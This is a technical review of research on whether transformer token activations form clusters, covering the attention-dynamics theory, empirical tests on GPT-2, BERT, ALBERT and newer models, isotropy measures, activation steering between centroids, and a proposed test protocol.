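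Merging can take a very long time. For two tokens at right angles, the cosine initially grows at a rate of $2/(e^\beta + 1)$, which is 0.54 for $\beta = 1$ but only 0.00025 for $\beta = 9$. With $\beta = 9$, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 converges about 440 times faster than a pair at right angles. Nearby tokens can therefore gather into groups long before the groups merge. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw two such temporary clusters for $\beta = 4$ and three for $\beta = 9$. They did not prove that these clusters form and last, and left this as an open problem.

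Temporary clusters do not always form, even in the simplified model. If all tokens start at right angles to one another, the cosines between them stay equal to one another as they rise from 0 to 1, so no group forms along the way. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that random starting points behave nearly the same way if the number of dimensions is large enough for the given $\beta$ and number of tokens.

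They also looked at one trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. As a paragraph from Wikipedia passed through the model's 24 layers, more and more pairs of tokens had a cosine near 1, and running the model for 48 layers strengthened the effect. They interpret this as clusters forming, but a narrowing cone would also raise the cosines.

### Assumptions that real models break

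The table shows which assumptions of the simplest version hold in the three model families that later experiments used.

| Assumption | GPT-2 | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity query, key and value matrices | No | No | No |
| No feed-forward parts | No | No | No |
| One attention head per layer | No | No | No |
| Every token attends to every other | No, only to earlier ones | Yes | Yes |
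| The same weights in every layer | No | No | Yes |
| Residual stream of fixed length | No, only the inputs to each part | Roughly | Roughly |
| Unlimited depth | 12 to 48 layers | 12 or 24 layers | 12 or 24 layers in training |

Tokens all attract one another when the value matrix is the identity, but when it is the negative identity they repel one another and the energy falls. A trained value matrix can make tokens attract along some directions and repel along others, and it can also rotate vectors. Feed-forward layers can also move two nearby tokens apart, but Geshkovski and colleagues leave these layers out because their methods can't handle them.

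The limit on depth matters just as much. If one layer counts as one unit of time, 48 layers at $\beta = 9$ would raise the cosine of two tokens at right angles by only about 0.01. We can therefore infer little from the proof that tokens eventually merge about what a real model does by its last layer.

Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, studied models in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, as in GPT-2. If the value matrix is the identity, then for any query and key matrices, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at the first token's starting point. The first token never moves because it can attend only to itself.

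The energy can fall in this version. For example, suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the first token is at 0 degrees on a circle, the second at 60 degrees and 98 later tokens at 90 degrees. The second token can't attend to the 98 later ones, so it moves away from them towards the first, and the total energy falls. Causal attention can therefore lower the energy even when all forces attract, so a drop in energy in GPT-2 is not evidence that tokens repel each other.

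In a simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 tokens on a circle with $\beta = 64$ gathered into seven clusters by time 150, and these were still in place at time 500. Clusters tend to form around tokens that start far enough from all earlier tokens. Karagodin and colleagues prove that such tokens barely move for a long time, and that if they were held completely still, they would attract all the others. But they don't prove that the others arrive before these slow tokens move away. They describe a similar gap in work on full attention. One study proved that tight clusters last and another that loose clusters form, but the loose clusters are not tight enough for the first proof to apply.

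High dimension is also a problem because random tokens in hundreds of dimensions start about 90 degrees apart. The simulation requires centres to be at least $4/\sqrt{\beta}$ radians apart, which is less than 90 degrees once $\beta$ exceeds about 6.5. Almost every token would then be its own centre, and there would be no groups before the final merging. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that trained value matrices first draw the tokens into a few dimensions, where groups could form.

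They also conjecture that for less special value matrices, whose eigenvalues are all different and positive, tokens end at two opposite points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove part of this conjecture and extend it to weights that change from layer to layer. Their proof requires a symmetric value matrix whose eigenvectors stay the same at every depth, and a particular structure in the query and key matrices. They acknowledge that trained models are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly.

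The largest eigenvalue also has to be positive, and Karagodin and colleagues found attention heads in ALBERT where it is negative. Nguyen and colleagues tested their result only in simulations, with 200 layers in up to 128 dimensions and with 5,000 identical blocks in two dimensions. Two tight opposite clusters would leave all cosines near 1 or −1, but the cosines in trained models are distributed differently. In GPT-2, for example, they average about 0.6 in most layers, with a broad spread around the mean.

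### Trained and random weights in GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT

*Part 1*, a 2026 LessWrong post subtitled "Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?", tests the theory on real networks. A second post describes the same project, so the two count as one study. The project used four sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of ALBERT, with ALBERT run for up to 48 layers. The untrained controls were GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base with random weights that had the same norms as the trained weights.

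The prompts were eight texts of about 23 to 512 tokens: a pair of unrelated sentences, part of a Wikipedia article on Charlotte Brontë, an 1861 letter, an academic passage, an excerpt from the *Iliad* in English, Python code, a passage of Camus in French and a mathematical text in LaTeX. A long sequence of full stops was an additional test.

At each layer, the project grouped each prompt's tokens separately with HDBSCAN, the density-based method described earlier, using cosine distance and a minimum cluster size of 2. The trained models had about 50 clusters per prompt at most depths, and the randomly initialized GPT-2 Large had slightly under 35. HDBSCAN left about half of the tokens unassigned. The figure of 50 can only apply to the longer prompts, since a 23-token prompt can have at most 11 clusters.

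The project's main measure of merging is the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9.

| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.87 to 0.97 | Not tested |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 to 0.16 | About 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base, 12 layers | About 0 | 1.0 from about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-base, run far beyond 12 layers | About 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 layers | Below 0.30 | Not tested |

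The project concludes from these results that the architecture makes tokens merge and that training produces weights that counteract this. As further support, it reports that the interaction energy fell in at least one layer of every trained run, whereas in untrained ALBERT it rose steadily for small $\beta$. For untrained GPT-2 Large, *Part 1* reports energy drops on most prompts, but the other post describes a steady rise. Since causal attention can lower the energy without any repulsion, neither result would show whether this conclusion holds for GPT-2.

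The post also claims to refute a prediction that tokens merge faster in higher dimensions, because tokens merged within about 24 layers in ALBERT-base while those in the wider ALBERT-xlarge had not merged after 48. But the theorem it cites states only that tokens eventually merge in three or more dimensions, not how fast.

The untrained control was most useful for checking a different measurement, which was how nearly each head's attention pattern splits into separate groups of tokens, with 0 meaning a complete split. Trained GPT-2 scored close to 0, which suggested that its heads keep attention within clusters. Untrained GPT-2 Large gave the same result, so the project attributed the low scores to the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones and withdrew the claim. ALBERT has no such rule. Its untrained version scored about 0.97, while some trained heads scored low, so training does seem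 to separate its attention into groups.

### A growing mean can look like merging

A high share of cosines above 0.9 may come from a cone with no clusters. In a round cloud with 1,280 dimensions, the hidden size of GPT-2 Large, all cosines lie close to $1/(1+r^2)$, where $r$ is again the typical distance from the mean relative to the mean's length. If $r$ falls from 0.36 to 0.30, the average cosine rises only from 0.885 to 0.917, but the share above 0.9 jumps from almost 0 to almost 1. A modest difference in the cone's width can therefore be mistaken for the difference between no merging and complete merging.

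Averaging can narrow the cone without bringing any two tokens closer. Suppose 512 tokens of length 1 are all at right angles to each other, and each layer adds the average of all activations to every token. The mean then doubles in every layer, but the differences between tokens do not change, so every pair stays 1.41 apart. The cosine between every pair is 0.89 after six layers and 0.97 after seven, so the share of pairs above 0.9 goes from 0 to 1 in one layer.

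This could happen in GPT-2, which does not rescale the residual stream between layers. ALBERT and BERT do rescale it, so a growing mean shrinks the distances between their tokens. In the example, rescaling every activation to length 1 after the seventh layer would reduce the distances from 1.41 to about 0.25, but the activations would still not form clusters.

For GPT-2 Large, the comparison therefore shows that the trained model has a wider cone than the random one, but not whether tokens merge into groups in either. The results for GPT-2 small fit the same explanation, because the average cosine of almost 1 that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's last layer would by itself put most pairs above 0.9. Training does not always widen the cone, since Machina and Mercer saw the last-layer average cosine rise during the training of Pythia-70M.

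One could settle this by excluding the first token, centring the trained and random activations separately, and plotting the individual cosines again. Separate peaks would indicate clusters, while a single peak near 0 would indicate only a cone.

### Effective rank

The project also measured merging with the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of activations uses. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the activations. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and

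$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is 1 if all activations lie along one line through the origin, and $d$ if they are spread equally over $d$ directions. Some studies square the singular values first, which gives the largest ones more weight. Squaring and centring can both change the result greatly. In the example with 512 tokens, the effective rank after seven layers is 242 by the formula above, 1.4 with squared singular values, and 511 after centring, with or without squaring.

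*Part 1* uses the unsquared formula without centring. In untrained ALBERT, the value quickly fell to between 1.1 and 1.6. Since all the cosines were also above 0.9, a value of 1.6 means tokens typically differ from their shared direction by little more than a fifth of its length, and possibly far less. This is good evidence that the cloud as a whole contracts in untrained ALBERT. In trained ALBERT-base, the share of cosines above 0.9 was near 0 at the normal depth of 12 layers, so the claim that training prevents the contraction is much better supported for ALBERT than for GPT-2.

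The effective ranks for GPT-2 are hard to interpret because *Part 1* gives about 1.6 for trained GPT-2 small, while the project's other post reports roughly 250 for the trained models in general. One possible reason is that the second calculation scaled every activation to length 1, which would remove the influence of a very long first-token activation. Calculating both versions with and without that token would show whether this is the cause.

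### Chance groups, few texts and old models

With a minimum cluster size of 2, HDBSCAN can find groups in noise. Suppose the distances among $n$ tokens were independent random numbers. Each token would then be its nearest neighbour's nearest neighbour with probability $(n-1)/(2n-3)$, so about half of all tokens would belong to a mutual pair by chance. HDBSCAN does not turn every such pair into a cluster, but there are many candidates.

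The reported clusters are small enough for this to matter. In a prompt of 450 tokens, 50 clusters that contain half the tokens have four or five members each on average. Models of different widths have similar numbers of clusters. The project describes this as striking and raises the question of whether the clusters are universal, but the similar counts may reflect the method, because all the models processed the same texts and HDBSCAN ran with the same setting for each. Running HDBSCAN on the Gaussian baseline used for the silhouettes would show how many clusters to expect by chance. Repeating the analysis with minimum cluster sizes of 5, 10 and 20 would show which clusters remain.

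The project also labels a group of mutual nearest neighbours "semantic" if its members are different strings and "duplicate" if they are the same string. But different strings can be close for reasons other than meaning, such as adjacent positions or the same part of speech. Cross-tabulating the clusters against position and part of speech would be a stronger test.

Eight texts are too few to show that clustering is universal, especially since each pair comes from a single text. GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT also date from 2018 to 2020. A better test would use several hundred texts, take pairs from different texts as well as the same one, and include current models with other kinds of normalisation and attention. Since only one size of GPT-2 had an untrained control, the test should also include untrained versions of every size, with several random seeds for each.

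The choice of random weights also affects the result. A model's weights before training are often much smaller than its trained weights, so random matrices with the trained norms are a different baseline from the starting weights. Using matched norms tests whether the particular arrangement of the learned weights matters, and using the starting weights shows what the network does before it has learned anything. Pythia's published checkpoints include the starting weights, so an analyst can follow the same network throughout training. If training makes the weights counteract merging, the tokens should spread out at some point during training.

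A difference between trained and random networks does not show which part of the network causes it. To test whether attention makes the cosines rise, the analyst can switch it off in the random network and see whether they still do. If so, the feed-forward parts or the constant vectors that many layers add must cause the rise. Measuring the average cosine and the centred distances before and after each part of the trained network would show where tokens move apart.

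### Following clusters through depth

HDBSCAN numbers its clusters separately at each layer, so cluster 3 at layer 10 may have nothing to do with cluster 3 at layer 11. The analyst has to match them by their members. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens two clusters share divided by the number that belong to either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

1. **Cluster:** Group the same token occurrences at every layer, with the same settings and without the first token.
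2. **Discard:** Set aside layers where the activations have contracted to nearly one point, because rounding errors then decide which tokens are neighbours.
3. **Match:** Calculate the Jaccard overlap of every cluster at one layer with every cluster at the next, and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total overlap. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching efficiently.
4. **Record:** Reject matches below a minimum overlap. An unmatched cluster at the later layer is new, and an unmatched one at the earlier layer has ended. If most of its members moved into a cluster that already has a match, record a merger.
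5. **Report:** For each layer, give the number of clusters, their sizes, and the fraction of tokens that HDBSCAN left unassigned.

*Part 1* discards layers with an effective rank below 2. This cut-off can also discard layers with real clusters. Two tight clusters at opposite points, the outcome that Nguyen and colleagues predict, lie on one line through the origin and have an effective rank of 1. After centring, the same is true of any two tight clusters. Before discarding a layer with a low effective rank, the analyst should therefore check whether the typical distance from the mean is tiny compared with the typical length of the activations. If it is not, the layer has not contracted to a point, and the analyst should keep it.

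The minimum overlap also has to be chosen carefully. *Part 1* accepts matches with an overlap of 0.1, but two clusters of five tokens exceed that by sharing a single token (1/9, or 0.11). If half of all tokens belong to clusters at the next layer, randomly shuffling the assignments would still leave a cluster of five with at least one member in some cluster 97% of the time. With a minimum overlap of 0.5, two clusters of five would have to share four tokens.

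With the lower threshold, the project followed 287 clusters through 48 layers of trained ALBERT-base on the Wikipedia text. The clusters lasted about 5 layers on average and 27 at most, with about 57 mergers, so most were short-lived even with this lenient matching. The model was trained at a depth of 12 layers, so describing it in normal use would require figures for the first 12 layers alone.

The unassigned fraction matters because the number of clusters can stay constant while most tokens leave them. Unassigned tokens may have nothing in common, so an analyst should not treat them as one cluster. To compare two layers, an analyst can calculate the adjusted Rand index over the tokens assigned to clusters in both, along with the share of tokens this leaves out.

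Some persistence of clusters across layers follows from the residual stream, because neighbours at one layer mostly remain neighbours at the next if the layer adds little. The project found that the pattern of similarities between tokens changed little from layer to layer in both the trained and untrained networks. A fairer test is to compare layers that are far apart, such as 5 and 25, and check whether clusters last longer in the trained network than in the untrained one. The analyst should also match the clusters with groups in the input embeddings, to identify those that only collect occurrences of one word.

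## Testing whether clusters affect the model's predictions

Clusters that appear only after training may still be a by-product that later layers don't use. One reason to expect them to affect the predictions is that the model's last step is a linear map, which separates labels most easily when activations with the same label lie close together.

### Whether a linear output layer requires clusters

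In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh argue more generally that training with a linear output layer pulls vectors with the same label together, and that the resulting clusters prevent the vectors from being isotropic.

1. A high silhouette requires small distances within a label and large distances between labels. They replace it with a simpler quantity, the sum of squared distances between pairs with different labels minus the sum between pairs with the same label.
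2. IsoScore is high if the list of variances $V$ points in nearly the same direction as a list of ones. The cosine between the two lists is $\sum_i V_i/(\sqrt{d}\,\|V\|)$. Each variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of points, so the numerator grows with every distance, including distances within a label. Isotropy therefore seems to require large distances exactly where the silhouette requires small ones.
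3. A linear classifier scores a label by the dot product of the vector $x$ with the label's own vector $w$, which equals $\tfrac12(\|x\|^2 + \|w\|^2 - \|x-w\|^2)$. Apart from changes in length, raising the correct score means moving $x$ towards $w$. At the optimum, all vectors with one label sit at a single point.

The correlations of −0.81 to −0.98 reported earlier come from 1,000 training updates that adjusted the vectors and a linear classifier together. The four tasks were to predict the sentiment of 10,662 sentences, the logical relation between the sentences in 9,842 pairs, the part of speech of words, and the broad meaning of words. Repeating the experiment on eight more tasks with three sentence models gave correlations between −0.84 and −0.94. Two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will correlate strongly, so these figures show little beyond the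 direction of the effect on these tasks.

The weak point of the argument is step 2, which drops $\|V\|$ from the cosine. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh acknowledge the omission, but it changes the conclusion. Only the total variance remains, and doubling every distance quadruples it without changing IsoScore.

The earlier example with clusters on all 768 axes showed that many clusters can be isotropic. A second arrangement shows how IsoScore depends on their number. Place $K$ tight clusters of equal size at the corners of a regular simplex, where all centres are equally far apart (a triangle for three clusters, a tetrahedron for four). The corners span $K-1$ dimensions and, by symmetry, have the same variance in each. In $d$ dimensions,

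$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{(K-1)-1}{d-1} = \frac{K-2}{d-1}$$

This agrees with the formula that Rudman and colleagues prove for a cloud that has equal variance in some dimensions and none in the others. It also follows from the original procedure. After rescaling, the $K-1$ non-zero variances each equal $\sqrt{d/(K-1)}$ and the squared distance from the vector of ones is $2d - 2\sqrt{d(K-1)}$, so the number of dimensions in use is $K-1$.

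| Tight clusters in 768 dimensions | Silhouette | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Close to 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Close to 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | Close to 1 | 0.13 |
| 400 | Close to 1 | 0.52 |
| 769 | Close to 1 | 1 |

Adding noise around the cluster centres reproduces the experiment. With ten centres placed 2 apart in 768 dimensions, shrinking round noise from length 3 to length 1 raises the silhouette from 0.10 to 0.42 and lowers IsoScore from 0.30 to 0.03. With 769 centres, the silhouette rises by the same amount, but IsoScore stays at 1. The conflict between the two measures therefore weakens steadily as the number of well-spread clusters grows. The sentiment task has two labels and the sentence-pair task has three, so both are in the range where the conflict is strongest.

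A language model has far more labels than dimensions, about 65 times as many in GPT-2 small. A regular simplex can't have that many corners in so few dimensions, but many other arrangements of centres have equal variance in every direction. Some tokens are much more common than others, which makes the variance less even, but this effect depends on the text, not on whether there are clusters. So a low IsoScore isn't evidence that a language model's activations form clusters.

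Step 3 is also weaker for language than for sentiment. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of language models and found that activations move towards the average for their next token as models grow and train for longer, and that this is correlated with better generalisation. But the activations can't all reach that average. If every activation before a pronoun were identical, the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" couldn't vary with context. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* proves for the binary case that activations must keep a minimum spread proportional to how much the context reveals about the choice.

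The same paper followed Pythia models through training. The share of variance between broad categories of next tokens peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to between 5% and 7% by mid-training. It then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. Prediction improved throughout, even though the categories became less distinct for much of training.

### Clusters of prompts and clusters of tokens

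Most experiments on clusters and predictions use one activation per prompt, taken at the last token, where the model produces its answer, and group the prompts by task or answer. In the theory of Geshkovski and colleagues, clusters are instead groups of tokens within a single text, which attention can draw together. Attention does not act between separate prompts, so their activations can end up close only because the weights map different prompts to similar vectors. A model may therefore have clear clusters of one kind and none of the other.

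Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, observed clusters of prompts form in a six-layer model they trained on 50 invented tasks. Each sequence consisted of an instruction, an input symbol and an output symbol. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model could identify the task only from the instruction. Instructions for the same task came from up to six patterns and could look quite different.

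The k-means clusters at the input symbol matched the tasks more closely as training progressed. Similar wording alone doesn't explain this match. When Wu and Varshney changed one word of an instruction and assigned the edited instruction to a new task, the two versions mostly fell into different clusters.

The clustering used the true number of tasks as the number of clusters, and sometimes ran on t-SNE output if that improved the match. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. The nearest-neighbour check avoids this problem because it uses the original activations. It also showed that instructions the model had never seen landed increasingly close to training examples of the same task.

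In the later layers, cluster quality correlated with accuracy at more than 0.6 over the course of training. But as with silhouette and IsoScore, quantities that both change with training will correlate anyway. A pretraining experiment comes closer to a causal test. A model that first learned to name the task behind each instruction later learned the tasks faster, and reached higher accuracy, than a model that first learned only to predict the instructions. But learning to name the task gives the model information about the task as well as the grouping, so the benefit may have nothing to do with how the activations are arranged.

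Wu and Varshney also tested five open language models on 16 real tasks in three categories: translation, grammar and factual knowledge. At the best layer, the adjusted Rand index between clusters and categories was 0.70 to 0.87. The input words might explain this agreement, because the input word came last in the prompt and the categories use different words, such as place names for factual questions and French or Italian words for translation. The invented tasks are better evidence because they share their inputs.

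### A jump between two layers

*Isotropy Cliffs* (August 2026) examines when activations begin to cluster by answer. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues gave five open models multiple-choice questions from four datasets: ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA on school science, Head-QA on healthcare, and the harder MMLU-Pro. They used four prompt formats, with zero, two or four solved examples, and recorded the last prompt token's activation at every layer.

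Averaged over these settings, IsoScore rises through the early layers of each model, peaks, and then drops between two adjacent layers in the middle or later part of the network. Between the same two layers, the activations separate by the letter of the correct answer.

| Model | Layers | Silhouette before and after | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with ten directions removed before the drop | Accuracy with ten directions removed after the drop |
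|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 and 27 | −0.02 and 0.23 | 78.9% | 77.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 and 24 | 0.02 and 0.27 | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 and 17 | 0.00 and 0.11 | 71.6% | 69.4% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 and 15 | −0.01 and 0.07 | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 18 and 19 | 0.04 and 0.10 | 69.4% | 62.3% | 35.4% |

The silhouette scores come from ARC-Easy and the accuracies from OpenBookQA. The labels are answer letters, so a cluster can contain questions on unrelated topics that share only the answer "B". The clusters match the letter the model is about to choose more closely than the correct letter. In Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, the adjusted Rand index after the drop was 0.94 with the model's choices and 0.65 with the correct answers.

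The simplex formula predicts this fall in isotropy for so few clusters. Four centres differ in at most three directions, so separating them puts more of the variance into a few directions. In Qwen3-8B, the ten directions with the most variance held 38% of the total at layer 23 and 63% at layer 24.

Across tasks, layouts and numbers of examples, accuracy tended to be higher when isotropy fell more steeply. The rank correlation between accuracy and the change in the logarithm of IsoScore was between −0.78 and −0.92 within each model and −0.84 overall. Part of this correlation comes from differences between the question sets, because isotropy hardly ever fell on MMLU-Pro, where all the models did worst. Within OpenBookQA alone, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy ranged from 37% to 67%, and about 0 for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy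 stayed between 80% and 86%. How steeply isotropy falls may therefore indicate whether a model can answer a type of question at all, but not which of two good prompts works better.

### Removing the clusters

Coskun and colleagues tested whether the drop in IsoScore matters by preventing it. They found the ten directions with the most variance among activations from 4,000 OpenBookQA questions, then removed each activation's component along those directions while the model answered other questions. This raised IsoScore and destroyed the clusters. After the drop, the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the model's choices fell to almost 0 in every model. Accuracy fell by 15 to 38 percentage points in four of the five models, whereas the same operation one layer earlier lowered it by 0.4 to 7 points.

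The size of the change alone can't explain this contrast. In Qwen2.5-3B, the ten directions held 57% of the variance before the drop and 73% after it, but removing them lowered accuracy by 1.6 points before the drop and 38 points after it. The main directions distinguish the answers after the drop, so removing them there deletes the answer. The answer may not yet have reached the last position before the drop, in which case the operation would have little to delete. A model that stored its answer on a continuous scale with no gaps would lose accuracy in the same way.

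The same researchers also ran the reverse test, adding the components after the drop instead of removing them. This makes the activations less isotropic, but accuracy changed by less than one point in every model, which supports this reading. Neither low isotropy nor greater separation seems to help once the answer is present.

Adding equal amounts of noise in all the directions that do not distinguish the letters would separate isotropy from information more cleanly. This raises IsoScore but preserves the differences between answers, so if accuracy does not fall, isotropy was not what mattered. A second control would remove ten directions that have just as much variance but do not distinguish the letters, to measure how much any removal of that size reduces accuracy.

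Qwen3-8B is the most informative case because it had the clearest clusters and lost only 3 points after the intervention at layer 24. Most of its correct answers therefore do not require the clusters at that layer. The clusters were absent for several layers after the intervention, then formed again around layer 28, about five layers later than usual. The model may recover by using attention in later layers to retrieve information from earlier positions again, but the experiment did not test this.

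### Moving activations from one cluster to another

Moving an activation to a different cluster is a more specific test than deleting the differences between clusters, because we can predict which new answer the model should give. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) moved activations between clusters in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test used 2,256 factual questions with 62 recurring answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports.

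Using questions about half of the subjects, Rana grouped the last-token activations by the answer the model gave, right or wrong, and averaged each group. He then tested these centroids on questions about the other subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32% of the test questions had activations nearest the centroid for the model's answer at layer 14. This share rose to 71% at layer 15 and eventually to 94%. The other models made a similar jump between 62% and 71% of the way through the network.

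These country clusters are less tied to an output token than clusters of answer letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a country's centroid built from one type of question, such as people's citizenship, also identified that country in questions about towns and films. It did so with 91% success near the end of the network, and removing the directions the model uses to write the answers' names made no difference. Rana notes that the clusters could still represent a plan to say a particular word, because such a plan doesn't have to lie along those directions.

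Rana then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and shifted each activation $h$ from the centroid of the given answer to that of the right one:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

Moving activations towards the right centroid at 90% of the network's depth corrected 97% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random moves of the same length produced the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases. At layers before the jump in readability, moves towards the right centroid corrected at most 1% of wrong answers.

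Centroids lie further apart in later layers, so the successful moves were also larger. To separate the effect of size from that of layer, Rana scaled the moves in Llama-3.2-1B. A move of 17% of the activation's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the layer of the jump and at most 2% at earlier layers. Even a move of 44% corrected no more than 4% at the earlier layers, the same as a random move of that size. Rana suggests that the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there, but did not test this.

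Random directions are a weak control because, in thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every difference between centroids, so it would rarely produce a specific answer however the activations were arranged. The moves towards a third, randomly chosen answer are more convincing. Near the end of the network, they produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases, so the direction of the move determines the answer. But these late moves were 42% to 49% of the activation's length, and so close to the output that they may have set the answer directly.

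Much smaller shifts can change the language of a reply. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimated centroids for English and several other languages from activations at the last prompt tokens of 512 matching examples. Shifting activations in intermediate layers towards the English centroid by about 0.3% of their length switched every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese response to English. Weak shifts back towards the original language in the upper layers did not restore it, even when their total size was similar. Because the two kinds of shift were in different layers, this doesn't show that responses switch to English more easily than from it.

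A shift given as a percentage of an activation's length, such as 0.3%, is hard to interpret because the shared mean that produces the cone adds to that length. If the shared mean in the artificial cloud had length 300 instead of 3, the entire distance between the two cluster centres would be 0.7% of an activation's length. The shift is more informative as a share of the typical distance from the mean, or of the distance between cluster centres.

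Both experiments show that the direction from one centroid to another affects the model's output. They don't show that a gap between the clusters matters, because moving an activation from one end of a continuous cloud to the other would also change the output.

### Regions where the output is stable

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found a first sign that GPT-2's output changes abruptly rather than gradually as an activation changes. Small random changes to a real activation affected the output less than the same changes to an artificial one drawn from a normal distribution. Real activations seemed to lie on plateaus, where the output is nearly constant.

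Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped the edges of these plateaus. They took the last-token activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, replaced $A$ with points on the straight line between them, and ran the rest of the model. If $F$ stands for the remaining layers, the change at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way is

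$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

For prompts with different continuations, such as one that ends "the street was very" and one that ends "the street was in", the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. For near-synonymous endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues interpret the sharp jump as evidence of two regions and the nearly straight line as evidence of one shared region.

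The evidence linking the jumps to meaning comes from three pairs of each kind, and the contrast was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. The evidence for the jumps is broader. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the median curve became steeper with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with further training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Preliminary results were similar for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

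In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the jumps in GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer between the change and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jumps sharper. When they fixed the outputs of the feed-forward parts at their averages along the path, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect. The theory of tokens attracting one another on a sphere leaves out the feed-forward parts, so it can't explain these boundaries.

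Stable regions differ from clusters because a region describes how later layers respond to an activation, while a cluster describes where activations occur. If real activations filled the whole line between $A$ and $B$, the output could still jump halfway along it, giving two regions but only one cluster. Testing whether regions correspond to clusters requires counting the real activations near the jump, which none of these interpolation experiments did.

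In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the plateaus end sooner in some directions than in others. They built concept directions from the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and compared moving along one concept with moving along a mixture of two. They summarised the result with an exponent $p$, which is 2 if mixtures and single concepts are equally effective after scaling, and larger if the model responds more to single concepts.

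The median exponent was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for differences between randomly paired activations. The exponent for concept directions was also above 2 in all six models tested, including Gemma-2-9B. The effect is small, since with an exponent of $p = 2.3$, a move along an equal mixture of two equally effective directions has to be only about 5% longer than a move along one of them to leave the plateau.

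Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour the explanation that plateaus arise because the network corrects small errors while preserving meaningful directions. They also consider the possibility that real activations lie on a continuous surface and that later layers return nearby points to it, which would produce plateaus without separate clusters.

### Comparing a move across the boundary with a move inside the cluster

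A test of clusters has to compare moves that differ only in whether they cross a cluster boundary. Each move must start and end at a real activation. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), plateaus, regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, surround real activations but not random points drawn from the same distribution. A control move that ends at an artificial point may therefore change the output because the model is less stable there.

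1. **Find the clusters on one set of texts.** Use the rest for the test, and set aside first tokens and other extremely long activations. Count the remaining activations along the line between two cluster centres to see whether there are fewer in the middle.
2. **Choose matched pairs.** For an activation $x$ in cluster A, pick another member of A and a member of cluster B at about the same distance from $x$, all from different texts. In the artificial cloud with noise of length 3, this is easy because typical distances are 4.24 within clusters and 4.69 between them. If the clusters are so tight that no match exists, compare equal steps along the path to B instead.
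3. **Move in small steps.** Replace $x$ with about 50 points along each path, and run the remaining layers each time. To keep the length fixed, rotate $x$ towards the target: $x(\theta) = \cos\theta\, x + \sin\theta\, \|x\|\, u$, where $u$ is the unit vector at right angles to $x$ in the plane that contains both activations. If the target has a different length, change the length evenly along the way.
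4. **Measure the output before it becomes probabilities.** Record the change in the final activation, and the difference between the scores of the two clusters' usual predictions. Even if that difference rises evenly from −10 to 10, the probability of the second prediction, with only these two in play, climbs from 0.7% to 99.3% in the middle half of the path. A plot of probabilities would then show a jump that the activations do not have.
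5. **Compare steps of equal size.** On the path to B, compare the step that crosses the boundary with steps that stay on A's side. They have the same direction, so a larger effect at the boundary can't be due to a direction to which the model is more sensitive everywhere. Then compare the total effect with that of the path inside A.
6. **Repeat over many texts, layers and pairs of clusters.** Treat each text as one observation. Run the same test on an untrained network and on a Gaussian cloud cut in half, with the halves standing in for A and B.

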